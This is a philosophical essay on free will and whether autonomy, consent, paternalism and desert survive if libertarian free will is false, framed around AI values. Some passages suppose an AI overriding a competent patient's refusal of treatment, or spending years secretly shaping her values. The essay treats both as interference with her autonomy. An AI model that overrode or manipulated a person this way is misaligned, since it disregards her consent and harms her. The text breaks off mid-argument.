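# Autonomy, consent and desert as AI values if libertarian free will is false

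## Free will and the values that seem to depend on it

Free will is the traditional name for a kind of control that people have, or believe they have, over their choices and actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common accounts of what makes an action up to someone. The first is that the person was able to do something else, and the second is that the person was the source of the action, a condition philosophers call sourcehood. In its strongest form, sourcehood requires a person to be the ultimate origin of what they do, so that the action does not trace back to factors beyond their control.

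Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether anyone has such control. The Stoics held that causes fix every human choice, but that a choice is still up to the person when it results from their own view of the options and not from outside compulsion. The Epicureans held that atoms sometimes swerve from their usual paths, which readers have often taken as an attempt to make room for free will. The dispute continues partly because so much seems to depend on it. People want others to leave their choices alone, to ask permission before treating or touching them, and to reward and punish according to desert. Philosophers, judges and doctors tend to use the word "free" when they explain why these things matter.

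### The positions

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including people's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* treats it as an empirical claim about what the laws are like, so it could turn out to be false. Even if determinism is true, people's choices are among the causes of what happens next, and a person who had chosen differently would have acted differently.

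Suppose a man sees a wallet on a café table, thinks for a moment, and steals it, and that his upbringing, the state of his brain and the sight of the wallet made this the only possible outcome. A compatibilist holds that a choice can be fully caused and still be free and responsible, so these causes do not by themselves excuse the thief. Whether he is responsible depends on how they worked, for example on whether he could have responded to a good reason to leave the wallet or was acting under a compulsion. A libertarian (in a sense unrelated to the political doctrine) holds that freedom requires choices that prior causes did not settle, and that people do make some choices like that. On this view the thief was not free, unless his own earlier free choices had made him the kind of man who would steal the wallet, but a libertarian will also doubt that every theft is determined in this way.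 A skeptic, in the sense used here, denies that anyone has the free will needed to deserve blame simply for what they did. Derk Pereboom's version of skepticism is called hard incompatibilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains that, on this view, people lack this kind of free will whether or not determinism is true, because neither causes beyond the thief's control nor mere chance would give him the kind of control over the theft that he would need to deserve blame.

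Libertarians and hard incompatibilists therefore agree about one thing, that determinism would rule out free will. Their best-known reason is the consequence argument, which Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen worked out in the late 1960s and the 1970s:

1. No one has any control over what the world was like before they were born.
2. No one has any control over what the laws of nature are.
3. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws together entail everything that anyone does.
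4. So if determinism is true, no one has any control over what they do.

The lecture notes *The Consequence Argument* describe the core idea as a "transfer of powerlessness". Write N*p* for "*p* is true and no one has any choice about it". The principle behind the last step is that if N*p* holds, and *p* entails *q*, then N*q* holds too. Let *p* be a full description of the remote past together with the laws, let *q* be the theft, and the thief has no choice about stealing. (The argument also needs the small step that someone with no control over the past and none over the laws has none over the two combined.)

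David Lewis gave the most influential reply. If determinism is true and the thief had left the wallet alone, then the past or the laws would have had to be different. The thief therefore seems to need a power to break the laws of nature, and Lewis agreed that such a power would be incredible. But he distinguished the ability to do something that would itself break a law, or cause a breach of one, from the weaker ability to do something such that, if one had done it, some law would not have held. Lewis thought the thief needed only the weaker ability, and that there was nothing absurd in his having it. However, this ability may be too easy to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Luke, an agoraphobic who cannot go outside because he cannot even choose to. Lewis's reply doesn't explain why Luke lacks the ability to go out while an ordinary person in a deterministic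 world, who happens to stay at home, has it. Compatibilists who want to keep the ability to do otherwise have to explain that difference.

Even if the consequence argument is sound, libertarians can accept every step and conclude that determinism is false, so the case against libertarian free will has to rest on a different argument.

### Why many philosophers reject libertarian free will

One source is the luck objection. If the man in the café had a real chance of walking away right up to the moment of choice, then there is a possible world exactly like ours until that instant in which he does walk away. His character, reasons and state of mind just before the choice are the same in both worlds, so nothing about him beforehand explains why he steals in one and not in the other. The difference looks like luck, and it is hard to see how he can be responsible for it. On this argument, indeterminism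 reduces his control over the outcome, although it was supposed to increase it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* covers several libertarian replies in detail. Christopher Franklin argues that the man's reasons do explain what he does, because his wish for money raised the probability of the theft and then caused it, though it might not have. Had he walked away, his wish to act rightly would have explained that. An objector can answer that he had both wishes in both worlds. Robert Kane imagines someone who, torn between conscience and temptation, tries to make both choices at once, so that whichever one comes about is something he was trying to bring about. Critics ask what makes the trying free. Alfred Mele suggests that a small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit, even if there was a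 chance until the last moment that he would snatch it, and that people build up fuller responsibility over a lifetime by shaping their own later odds. That seems right about the boy, but it is less obvious that a long run of slightly lucky choices adds up to the control that would make a severe punishment deserved.

Other libertarians say that the agent causes the decision and that nothing causes the agent to do so. They take the agent to be a lasting thing rather than a bundle of events and mental states. The luck objection also applies to this view in much the same form. In the encyclopedia's example, Leo is deciding whether to lie. In one world he causes a decision to tell the truth and in another he causes a decision to lie, though the two worlds are identical until that moment. Defenders of agent causation reply that the difference is Leo exercising his free will, not luck. This is a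 good answer only if causing a decision in this way is exercising free will.

Uncaused causes also fit badly with physics. On a widely held view, causes everywhere else in nature are events or states, so "the sun caused the sunburn" is shorthand for something about the sun's radiation. Human agents would then be an exception. Pereboom goes further and argues that agent causes would have to stand outside the laws of nature, and that the evidence is against their existence. Some metaphysicians have tried to make human agents less exceptional by arguing that things, and not only events, are basic causes throughout nature. But then an electron might be an undetermined cause of what it does, just as Leo is, so something else must make Leo free, perhaps that he acts for a purpose.

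Most libertarian theories of free will require indeterminism at particular points in the processes that lead to a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that current knowledge of the brain gives little evidence for or against this, so whether anyone meets the libertarian requirements remains open. The discussion below assumes that no one does, without trying to prove it.

The premise is weaker than determinism, because it can be true even if determinism is false. Quantum mechanics has deterministic and indeterministic interpretations, and physicists and philosophers disagree about which is right. Suppose an indeterministic one is correct, and some events in the thief's brain are a matter of chance. Determinism is then false, but the thief still has no libertarian free will unless the chance occurs in the right place and somehow leaves him in control of the result. Ted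 Honderich adds that chance among particles may not matter much at the scale of people and their choices, where what he calls "determinism-where-it-matters" could still hold. The premise is also consistent with both compatibilism and skepticism.

### Autonomy, consent, paternalism and desert

Autonomy is governing one's own life by one's own values and judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual conditions for it into competence (rational thought, self-control, the absence of serious self-deception) and authenticity, meaning that the desires a person acts on are in some sense their own. It also distinguishes autonomy from freedom, which it describes as the ability to act without obstacles. But writers often connect the two. Kant, whose moral philosophy made autonomy central, held that people who reason about what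 to do must think of themselves as free. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook shaped modern medical ethics, write that the autonomous individual "acts freely in accordance with a self-chosen plan". Any definition of autonomy has to account for the fact that its basic form, as opposed to a lofty ideal, is supposed to be something most adults have. If libertarian free will is false, a definition that required it would mean that nobody was autonomous.

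Valid consent is permission that makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. Without a patient's consent, for example, a surgeon's cut may be an assault. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes consent as a way for competent adults to permit what would otherwise violate their rights. Valid consent has three standard conditions. The person must be competent, meaning able to understand and weigh the decision. They must have the relevant information, such as the main risks and the alternatives. And they must consent voluntarily, without force, threats or fraud. *The Nuremberg Code*, a set of rules for medical research written in response to Nazi experiments, uses the word "free" for the last condition. It requires that people be able "to exercise free power of choice", without force, fraud, deceit, duress or other kinds of coercion.

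Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice against their will for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines it in nearly those terms, and a later version gives more exact conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it happens without their consent, and the person interfering acts only out of a belief that it will improve the other's welfare. Because that definition includes autonomy and consent, anyone who concluded that neither exists would have trouble saying what paternalism interferes with. John Stuart Mill opposed nearly all paternalism towards adults, partly because he thought people usually know their own interests best. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin finds another argument in Mill, based on the value of free choice itself, whatever the choice leads to.

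Basic desert means deserving blame, praise or punishment just for having knowingly acted wrongly or well, regardless of the good or harm that results from giving it. Some skeptics explain the idea with an all-knowing judge who rewards and punishes people after death, when nobody is left to deter or reform. If it could still be right for the judge to treat a thief worse than an honest man, the thief has basic desert. A parent who scolds a child only to improve the child's behavior doesn't rely on basic desert. Basic desert is the value most closely tied to free will. It seems unfair to make people suffer for what was never up to them, and many philosophers define free will as the control a person needs to be morally responsible, with basic desert in mind.

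People thus explain all four ideas with the word "free", but that is weak evidence that rejecting one means rejecting the others, because the word's meaning varies. A philosopher who says that a thief deserves prison only if he acted freely means that the theft must have had a certain kind of origin. A research ethics committee that asks whether a volunteer agreed freely mostly wants to know whether money, pressure or lies influenced the decision.

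Developers who want an AI to respect people's free choices, or to treat people as they deserve, may well state those aims in ordinary language, and the AI may take the words to refer to libertarian freedom. If it later comes to believe that there is no such freedom, part of what it values will concern something that does not exist, which some researchers call an ontological crisis. The AI might then drop the value, or it might look for whatever real thing people had been referring to as "free" and go on caring about that. The difference would matter greatly to anyone whose choices the AI could override.

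### Ruth's case

Ruth is a competent adult who has been ill for some time. Her doctors offer a treatment and explain it, and she understands what it involves and what is likely to happen without it. Nobody pressures her either way, and she refuses. An AI predicts that the treatment would give her ten more good years, and it could make sure she gets it anyway.

Medical ethics has cases close to this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* raises the prospect of patients refusing treatments that reliable algorithms or large language models predict they would be glad to have had, and mentions it alongside Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions. A common defence of consent is that it protects patients, since people tend to know their own good better than their doctors do and care about it more. That defence gives little reason to respect Ruth's refusal if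 the AI's forecast is better than her own. Any reason to leave her alone must then rest largely on something other than her welfare, and the usual candidate is her autonomy. Her case doesn't involve desert, because nobody thinks she should suffer for refusing, so it is a fair test of whether autonomy and consent need the kind of freedom that desert seems to need.

Current practice supports her. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, notes wide agreement that doctors should typically respect an autonomous refusal even when they believe it is against the patient's interests. He quotes the English judge Lord Donaldson, who held that a competent patient has an absolute right to decide, even if the reasons for the choice are "irrational, unknown or even non-existent". This protection depends on competence. In another English case that Pugh discusses, a judge found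 that a woman with anorexia could not validly refuse treatment because her fear of gaining weight left her unable to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating. Ruth can weigh the advantages and disadvantages of her own choice. Neither judge's test, as Pugh reports it, depends on whether earlier causes settled what the patient would decide.

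## Compatibilism, the view that caused choices can be free

Compatibilism is the most popular position on free will among professional philosophers, and almost 60 percent of them accepted it in a survey cited in *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025). Compatibilists disagree about what makes a choice free and whether a free person must be able to do otherwise, but they generally start from distinctions people already make. For example, people distinguish a thief from a kleptomaniac, and a contract signed willingly from one signed at gunpoint. Compatibilists try to work out what these distinctions depend on, and argue that it can exist in a fully deterministic world.

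Two variations on Ruth's case make the accounts easier to compare. Suppose her son, who wants his inheritance soon, has told her that she will never see her grandchildren again unless she refuses the treatment. Or suppose a high fever has made her delirious, and she refuses because she believes the nurses are poisoning her. Hardly anyone thinks a doctor must respect either refusal. A good account should explain what is wrong with both without implying that the same is true of Ruth's original, calm refusal.

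### Frankfurt's case against alternatives

"I had no choice" is usually a good excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), people who offer such excuses can naturally be read as appealing to the general principle that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. If the consequence argument is sound, nobody in a deterministic world could have done otherwise. A compatibilist therefore has to answer that argument, as Lewis tried to, or reject the principle, as Frankfurt did in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969).

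Frankfurt starts with threats. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts purely out of fear, he is not responsible for the act. But he might act only on his earlier decision, even though he is a reasonable man who would otherwise have given in to the threat. The threat then has no influence on what he does, and Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

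An objector can say that this Jones did have an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the story. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can tell in advance what Jones is about to decide, perhaps from a twitch in his face. If Jones is about to decide on anything else, Black will use hypnosis, a potion or direct control of his brain to make him decide to do it. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

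The lecture notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describe a common reply, known as the flicker of freedom, that Jones could at least have shown the other sign, which would have made Black intervene. But it is hard to see how the mere ability to twitch differently could make him blameworthy. Some compatibilists reject the strategy for another reason. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Kadri Vihvelin argues that these stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the commonsense view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

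I think the more serious gap is that Black does nothing, while in a deterministic world the causes that leave the café thief no alternative also produce the theft.

Someone could therefore accept the verdict on Jones and still hold that determinism excuses people. Frankfurt saw that if the principle excused everyone who acted because they could not have done otherwise, determinism might excuse everyone. He proposes that a person is excused only if they acted solely because they could not have done otherwise, and not because it was what they really wanted to do. The thief wanted the money, so he has no excuse. An incompatibilist will reply that the thief's wanting it was never up to him either, and the story about Black does not answer that objection.

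On this principle, Ruth's refusal is not her own if she refuses only because of her son's threat, but it is her own if she had already decided to refuse and the threat made no difference. Frankfurt admits that it is very hard to know which has happened, so a sensible doctor would ask her again away from her son. Delirium needs a different account, because the delirious Ruth does what she wants to do.

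His argument also shows that consent involves more than responsibility. Suppose an AI in Black's place would alter Ruth's brain if she were about to refuse treatment. If she agrees without its intervention, she may be fully responsible for agreeing. But nobody has left the decision to her, because a refusal would have had no effect. A patient's right to consent partly protects the power to refuse and have that refusal respected. Ruth can have that power in a deterministic world, since it depends on what other people, or an AI, would do if she refused.

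### Desires about desires

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is about what someone "really wants". A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the first-order desire that actually moves them to act. A therapist might want to feel a craving for heroin, to understand his patients better, without wanting the craving to make him take any. When someone does want a particular desire to move them, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. He thinks only creatures with such volitions are persons, and he calls the others, including animals and very young children, wantons.

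Frankfurt compares three drug addicts who all have an irresistible craving. The first hates his addiction and fights it, but always fails. He takes the drug against his will, because the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to be moved by. The second is a wanton, who has no view about which of his desires should win. The third is delighted with his addiction and would renew it if it began to fade. His will is not free, since the craving would win whatever he thought of it, but Frankfurt says he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it.

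Frankfurt considers his theory neutral about determinism because a person's will can match their second-order volitions whether causes, chance or something else produced the match. He also questions what libertarian freedom would add. In Roderick Chisholm's version, a man who moves his hand causes an event in his brain that no earlier event caused. Frankfurt sees no reason why a rabbit moving its leg could not do the same, or why anyone should care about having this ability, since they might notice no difference without it.

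This account is close to the authenticity condition on autonomy, which requires that the desires a person acts on be their own. If Ruth refuses because she wants to spend her time at home, and she is content to be moved by that desire, she satisfies the account. The other two Ruths might satisfy it too. Under threat, she may fully endorse being moved by her love for her grandchildren, and in her delirium, she may fully endorse being moved by her fear of the nurses. Valid consent depends on whether someone has coerced her and whether her beliefs have lost contact with reality, and the match between her desires does not show either.

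Gary Watson also objected that second-order desires are simply further desires, so it is unclear why they should have any special authority to represent the person. Frankfurt answers that once a person commits decisively to a desire, there is no further question to ask at a higher level. Watson instead distinguishes desires from values. A mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath sees nothing good in doing it. If the urge moved her to act, she would be unfree because her own motives had kept her from what she values. Watson's distinction fits the ordinary idea of autonomy, living by one's own values and judgment, rather better than a ranking of desires does.

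But other people can shape values too. Watson objects to Frankfurt's account by asking whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth to want the lives it has planned for them, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. He concedes that the objection also applies to his own account. Frankfurt accepts that manipulation need not remove responsibility. If someone deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, the manipulator and the addict may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick two switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for a light going on.

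That may be right about blame, but it is much less convincing about autonomy. Suppose an AI spends years quietly shaping Ruth's values until she wants whatever treatment it recommends. It never has to override her because she never refuses anything, and her desires don't conflict with one another. Most people would still say it had interfered with her autonomy. A compatibilist can agree by adding a condition about how people acquire their values, but then has to explain why manipulation undermines autonomy and an ordinary upbringing does not. Derk Pereboom builds his best-known argument against compatibilism on this difficulty.

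### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer also denies that responsibility requires alternatives. In *The Value of Moral Responsibility* (1999), he distinguishes regulative control, which includes real alternatives, from guidance control, which does not. For example, a learner driver turns right while her instructor, who has a second steering wheel, is ready to turn the car right if she doesn't. She has guidance control of the car, although she could not have made it go anywhere else.

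Fischer and Ravizza develop this view in detail in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book. On their account, a person has guidance control when an action comes from the person's own reasons-responsive "mechanism", the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. To test whether a mechanism is responsive, one keeps it fixed and asks what it would lead the person to do in different circumstances. Determinism does not interfere with this test, because it settles only what happens in the actual circumstances.

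The test has two parts: receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. Moderate reasons-responsiveness requires a person to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. It requires much less reactivity. The same mechanism need only lead the person to act differently in some possible situation because there is a good reason to do so. The reactivity requirement is weaker because people often see what they ought to do and don't do it, and a stricter one would excuse them all.

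The café thief passes both tests. He is receptive to reasons because he understands that the owner will miss the money, and he would see even more reason to leave the wallet if it belonged to a child. He is reactive to reasons because he would have left it alone if a police officer had been sitting at the next table. A kleptomaniac fails on reactivity if his urge would make him steal the wallet however strong the reasons not to, even if he recognises those reasons. Someone who sees that a fine of a hundred pounds is a reason not to steal, but can't see that a fine of a thousand is one, fails on receptivity.

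Receptivity is very close to the competence that valid consent requires. Ruth has it, because she would weigh her decision differently if the treatment were painless or the benefit smaller. The delirious Ruth does not, because she takes every reassurance from the nurses as more evidence of the plot. The threatened Ruth is clearly receptive. She is responding sensibly to a reason her son gave her, and her refusal is invalid because of what he did, not because of any defect in her control. Voluntariness, at least in cases like hers, depends mainly on how other people have treated the person choosing.

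The standard of reactivity seems too low. Luke, the agoraphobic, might run outside if his house were on fire. If that is enough, he has guidance control when he stays in on an ordinary day, which seems wrong. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that the fire sets off a different mechanism, but they would then need a principled way to tell mechanisms apart. Receptivity has a similar problem. The woman with anorexia in the English case may have responded well to reasons about everything except food. Consent depends on whether a person can weigh the reasons that bear on the particular decision.

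The requirement that the mechanism be the person's *own* is meant to deal with manipulation. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, people make a mechanism their own by coming to see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world, and as fair targets of other people's reactions to what they do. If a surgeon installed a new way of deliberating in a man last night, he has not done this. Someone raised by manipulators from birth might do it in the normal way, so the requirement deals better with sudden interference than with gradual interference.

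### List and the level of agents

Critics often say that compatibilism changes the subject by giving the name "free will" to something weaker than what people wanted. List tries to avoid this charge by requiring that a being with free will have alternatives to choose from, a requirement that Frankfurt and Fischer drop. He also requires that the being act on goals and beliefs, and that its intentions make the difference to what it does. This last condition means that it would not have acted as it did without the intention, and that with the same intention it would have done the same in similar circumstances.

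List's defence of alternatives depends on the level at which we describe a person. Suppose two states of the thief's brain, *a*₁ and *a*₂, differ in the positions of a few molecules, but he has the same beliefs, wishes and character in both. The laws of physics lead from *a*₁ to the theft and from *a*₂ to his walking away. Each physical state has only one possible outcome, so physics is deterministic. But a description of the thief as a person treats *a*₁ and *a*₂ as a single state, *A*, after which he may steal the wallet or leave it. List argues that this is the level that matters, because economists, historians and judges can't explain what people do without treating them as agents with options.

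An incompatibilist will answer that the thief's brain was actually in state *a*₁, and that he had no control over that. The luck objection also seems to apply again. If his whole psychology was consistent with either outcome, a difference of a few molecules settled which one occurred. List's control condition links the thief's action to his intention, but does not explain why he formed that intention rather than the other.

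The charge of changing the subject also depends on what people want the concept for. As List points out, a judge who distinguishes a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker does not ask whether the criminal controlled everything that formed his character. A skeptic can accept that and still doubt that the planner deserves to suffer. It is harder to press the charge about consent, because a doctor who asks whether Ruth is choosing freely wants to know about her understanding, her state of mind and her son. (Whether the words "free will" refer to something of this kind or to something that does not exist is a separate question.)

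An example from List suggests that an AI's ability to predict Ruth's refusal does not make her refusal less free. List's friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant because they know what he likes, but he still chooses it. Similarly, if Ruth has settled values, someone who knows them can predict what she will do.

List's three conditions are too weak to serve as a test of consent. He says that a competent adult signing a contract normally meets them and that a drunk person does not, but it is not obvious why a drunk person fails, since drunk people have goals, options and intentions that move them. So does Ruth when she is delirious, and she certainly meets the conditions when her son threatens her. List also thinks that great apes plausibly have free will in his sense, but that moral responsibility requires a further capacity for moral thought. Valid consent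 must likewise require more than free will as he defines it.

### Strawson on resentment

P. F. Strawson approached the problem by looking at how people react to each other. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you have reason for resentment only if he did it out of contempt. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes. They are reactions to the good or ill will people show in their actions, and he thinks ordinary human relationships would be impossible without them.

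People give up resentment for two kinds of reason. Sometimes they learn that an injury did not show ill will, as when "he didn't know", "he was pushed" or "they left him no alternative". They stop resenting that act but still treat the person as a responsible adult. In other cases they learn that the person is, for example, a small child or severely deluded. They then tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and see the person as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained".

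Determinism is not a reason of either kind. It does not imply that everyone acts in ignorance or under pressure, or that nobody ever shows ill will. Nor does it imply that everyone is deluded. Strawson points out that children become responsible gradually, and that it would be absurd to think their behaviour gradually stops being determined as they grow up.

He also makes the weaker argument that abnormality could not be everyone's condition. That is true by definition if "abnormal" means "unusual", but everyone in a town could still catch the same fever and become delirious. Determinism matters here only if it takes away the capacities that delirium takes away, and it does not.

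Incompatibilists have a good reply, which R. Jay Wallace calls the generalization strategy. They grant that nobody mentions determinism when excusing a person with a phobia, but argue that the excuse works because she could not help what she did, and that if determinism is true, nobody can help what they do. Watson suspects that this generalizes too hastily from a few examples. Few phobias have a strictly deterministic explanation, and they may excuse people because they do not respond to the person's own judgment.

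The pleas Strawson lists correspond closely to the conditions of valid consent. "He didn't know" corresponds to the need for information, "they left him no alternative" to voluntariness, and "he's only a child" to competence. The threatened Ruth is still a responsible adult, and the fault is her son's. The delirious Ruth is, for the moment, someone to look after and treat. The calm Ruth is neither threatened nor delirious, and overriding her decision treats her as if she were. Strawson knew that people can take the objective attitude to normal adults, even for those adults' own good, but he thought human beings could not keep it up for long.

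That part of Strawson's defence depends on human nature. An AI might feel no resentment or gratitude and easily maintain an objective attitude permanently, in which case his claim about human limits would give it no reason to respect Ruth's decision. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, doubts that Strawson's central argument rests on such limits, because he twice accuses his opponents of a kind of contradiction. But Strawson's observations about excuses hold no matter who is judging.

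### Responsibility as something people want

Strawson adds that if people could choose whether to keep the reactive attitudes, they should decide by what human life would gain or lose. Susan Wolf objects that this might only justify living a lie, since it could be useful to treat people as responsible when they are not. In *Contracting Responsibility* (2000), Lenman answers by asking what would make it fair to hold people responsible.

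Lenman imagines a country called Freedonia, where determinism is true and everyone knows it. When Freedonians grow up, they choose whether to become fully responsible citizens. Those who accept gain trust and respect, but they can be resented and punished if they do wrong. Those who decline keep a status something like a child's. Most accept. They did not choose the characters they have by then, but they know themselves fairly well, they can govern their behaviour by reasons, and how their lives go will depend largely on what they are like. Accepting is a gamble that a reasonable person could take, and he thinks it is fair to hold them to it.

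One might ask whether people are responsible for having accepted the bargain. Lenman replies that it is enough if they understood it and nobody put undue pressure on them. These are conditions of valid consent, and he assumes people can meet them in a deterministic world. His argument therefore derives the fairness of blame from consent. If the argument works, consent cannot depend on whatever freedom blame requires. A skeptic who thinks it fails can reject his view of blame and still accept his assumption about consent.

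Real people never get to make this choice, so Lenman suggests that a rational person would accept the gamble if asked at the start of adult life. That seems plausible for someone with a stable character and good prospects, but less so for an eighteen-year-old with a violent temper, who faces a much worse gamble through no fault of his own. Lenman replies that this sort of luck would exist even if determinism were false.

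His account also explains why many people would feel insulted if others stopped holding them responsible. Adults readily override a child's wishes for the child's own good, but largely stop doing so once the child becomes a responsible adult. An AI that overrode Ruth's refusal would return her to the status of a child. However, Lenman treats the benefits and risks of adult status as inseparable, and they may not be. A hospital can respect Ruth's decision without taking a view on whether criminals deserve to suffer.

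### What compatibilists say about desert

If any of these accounts is broadly right, autonomy, consent and the objection to paternalism all survive in full. Ruth can understand her situation, weigh it by her own values and decide without pressure, whatever caused her to have those values. An AI could not dismiss her refusal on the ground that it had causes, though it does not follow that the refusal must outweigh ten good years of life.

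Compatibilists agree much less about desert. On the simplest compatibilist view, as Lenman describes it, punishment is justified because it deters and reforms. Strawson thought this left out something vital. He held that the willingness to see an offender suffer goes together with moral indignation, and that these attitudes account for everything people mean by desert. McGeer (2014) nevertheless reads him as a consequentialist who defends the practice of holding people responsible partly by its effects. Watson hopes that one could give up retribution and keep responsibility, but he is not sure what it would then mean to call a criminal responsible. In Freedonia, wrongdoers suffer because they accepted the risk. This is not basic desert, because it depends on an agreement.

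A compatibilist who wants to defend basic desert therefore needs a further argument. Showing that the thief acted on his own desires, or that he could respond to reasons, justifies holding him to account, but it doesn't show that an all-knowing judge should make him suffer when nobody could benefit. Apart from Strawson's appeal to attitudes that people already have, these accounts contain little argument for that claim.

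## Skepticism about desert

Skeptics can accept nearly everything compatibilists say about the café thief and still deny that he deserves blame just for taking the wallet.

### Galen Strawson's Basic Argument

Galen Strawson's *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) gives the most general argument for this view. He uses "true" moral responsibility to mean the kind that basic desert requires. If people had it, it would at least make sense to say that they could justly be rewarded with heaven or punished with hell. Someone can believe in this kind of responsibility without believing in heaven or hell, as many atheists have.

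His case against it, which he calls the Basic Argument, goes roughly as follows:

1. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on how they are mentally, for example on their desires and values.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are, at least in some important mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for how they are, they must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
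4. They could make such a choice only in the light of preferences or values they already had. Call these P1.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, they must be truly responsible for having P1, so they must have chosen P1 too.
6. They could have chosen P1 only in the light of still earlier values, P2, which they must also have chosen, and so on.
7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

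Suppose that the thief had tried to become more honest when he was twenty, and had given up after a month. Whether he tried, and how long he kept it up, depended on what he was already like. Chance doesn't help him either. If a random event in his brain made him greedy, he is no more responsible for his greed than if he had inherited it. The argument therefore works whether or not determinism is true. Strawson concludes that it is exactly as just to punish people for their actions as for the natural colour of their hair. (He means ultimately just. Punishing thieves may reduce theft, whereas punishing people with red hair would achieve nothing.)

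The regress in the later steps is hard to fault, so most of the disagreement is about step 2. A compatibilist will say that the thief is responsible because of how he came to act, wherever his character came from. Strawson agrees that people can have this kind of responsibility, but he thinks it is too weak to make anyone's suffering ultimately just. Another reply is that a person has a self that is separate from their character and decides whether to follow it. Strawson answers that this self would also decide as it did because of the way it was, so the regress would start again.

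According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele objects that accounts of free action often try to explain how an action can be up to someone even if their character was not. Defenders of the argument find it very counterintuitive that a person could be responsible for an action when nothing that contributed to it was up to them. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, thinks common sense supports both sides. That seems right, since many people blame a thief less when they hear about his brutal childhood, but hardly anyone, before blaming a thief, asks whether he chose his values.

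In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna (2014) makes the related complaint that the demand for an ultimate origin only expresses what incompatibilists already believe, so it can't serve as an argument against anyone who doubts it. He notes that Derk Pereboom accepts a similar demand but argues for it separately.

### Professor Plum

Pereboom begins with a case in which most readers will be reluctant to blame Professor Plum for killing Ms. White, and then removes the strange parts of the story one at a time. In every version, Plum kills her for selfish reasons and meets the conditions for moral responsibility that leading compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character, the desire that moves him is not irresistible, and he wants it to move him. His deliberation responds to reasons, and he can generally control his behaviour in light of moral reasons.

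Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, gives the latest version of the first case. A team of neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts to think about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have decided to kill her otherwise. But he often reasons selfishly anyway, and the same kind of reasoning would have led him to spare her if his reasons had been different. Pereboom's intuition is that Plum is not responsible in the basic desert sense.

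Caruso's (2014) summary of Pereboom's book *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* sets out the other three cases. Each step from one case to the next depends on the claim that no difference between them could make Plum responsible.

| Case | What leads Plum to kill White | Why Pereboom reaches the same verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Neuroscientists press the button just before he deliberates. | This is the starting intuition. |
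| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. | It makes no difference whether they acted a few seconds or forty years before the decision. |
| 3 | His community trained him to reason this way before he was able to resist. | He had no more control over the training than over the programming, and no other difference matters. |
| 4 | He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe. | It doesn't matter that nobody planned the result. A machine that came into existence by chance could have done what the neuroscientists did, and Plum would still not be responsible. |

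Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision. If so, nobody in a deterministic world deserves praise or blame in the basic sense. For worlds where some choices are undetermined, he relies on the luck objection and on the conflict between agent causation and physics.

### The soft-line reply

In a soft-line reply, a compatibilist looks for a difference between two neighbouring cases that makes Plum responsible in one but not the other. Fischer, for example, holds that Plum is responsible in Case 2 but not in Case 1, because in Case 1 the process that leads to the killing is not Plum's own.

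Pereboom answers that passing influences affect people's reasoning all the time. Someone may behave badly after hearing that the home team lost, and a bad smell can make people judge others more harshly. A compatibilist would still say that these people's reasoning was their own, and Pereboom thinks the button is no different. He also imagines that selfishness can be measured in units. The neuroscientists induce exactly 15 units, the minimum that will make Plum kill White in the circumstances. They don't give Plum an irresistible urge, because if he had just had an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16 units to make him kill her, and he would have spared her.

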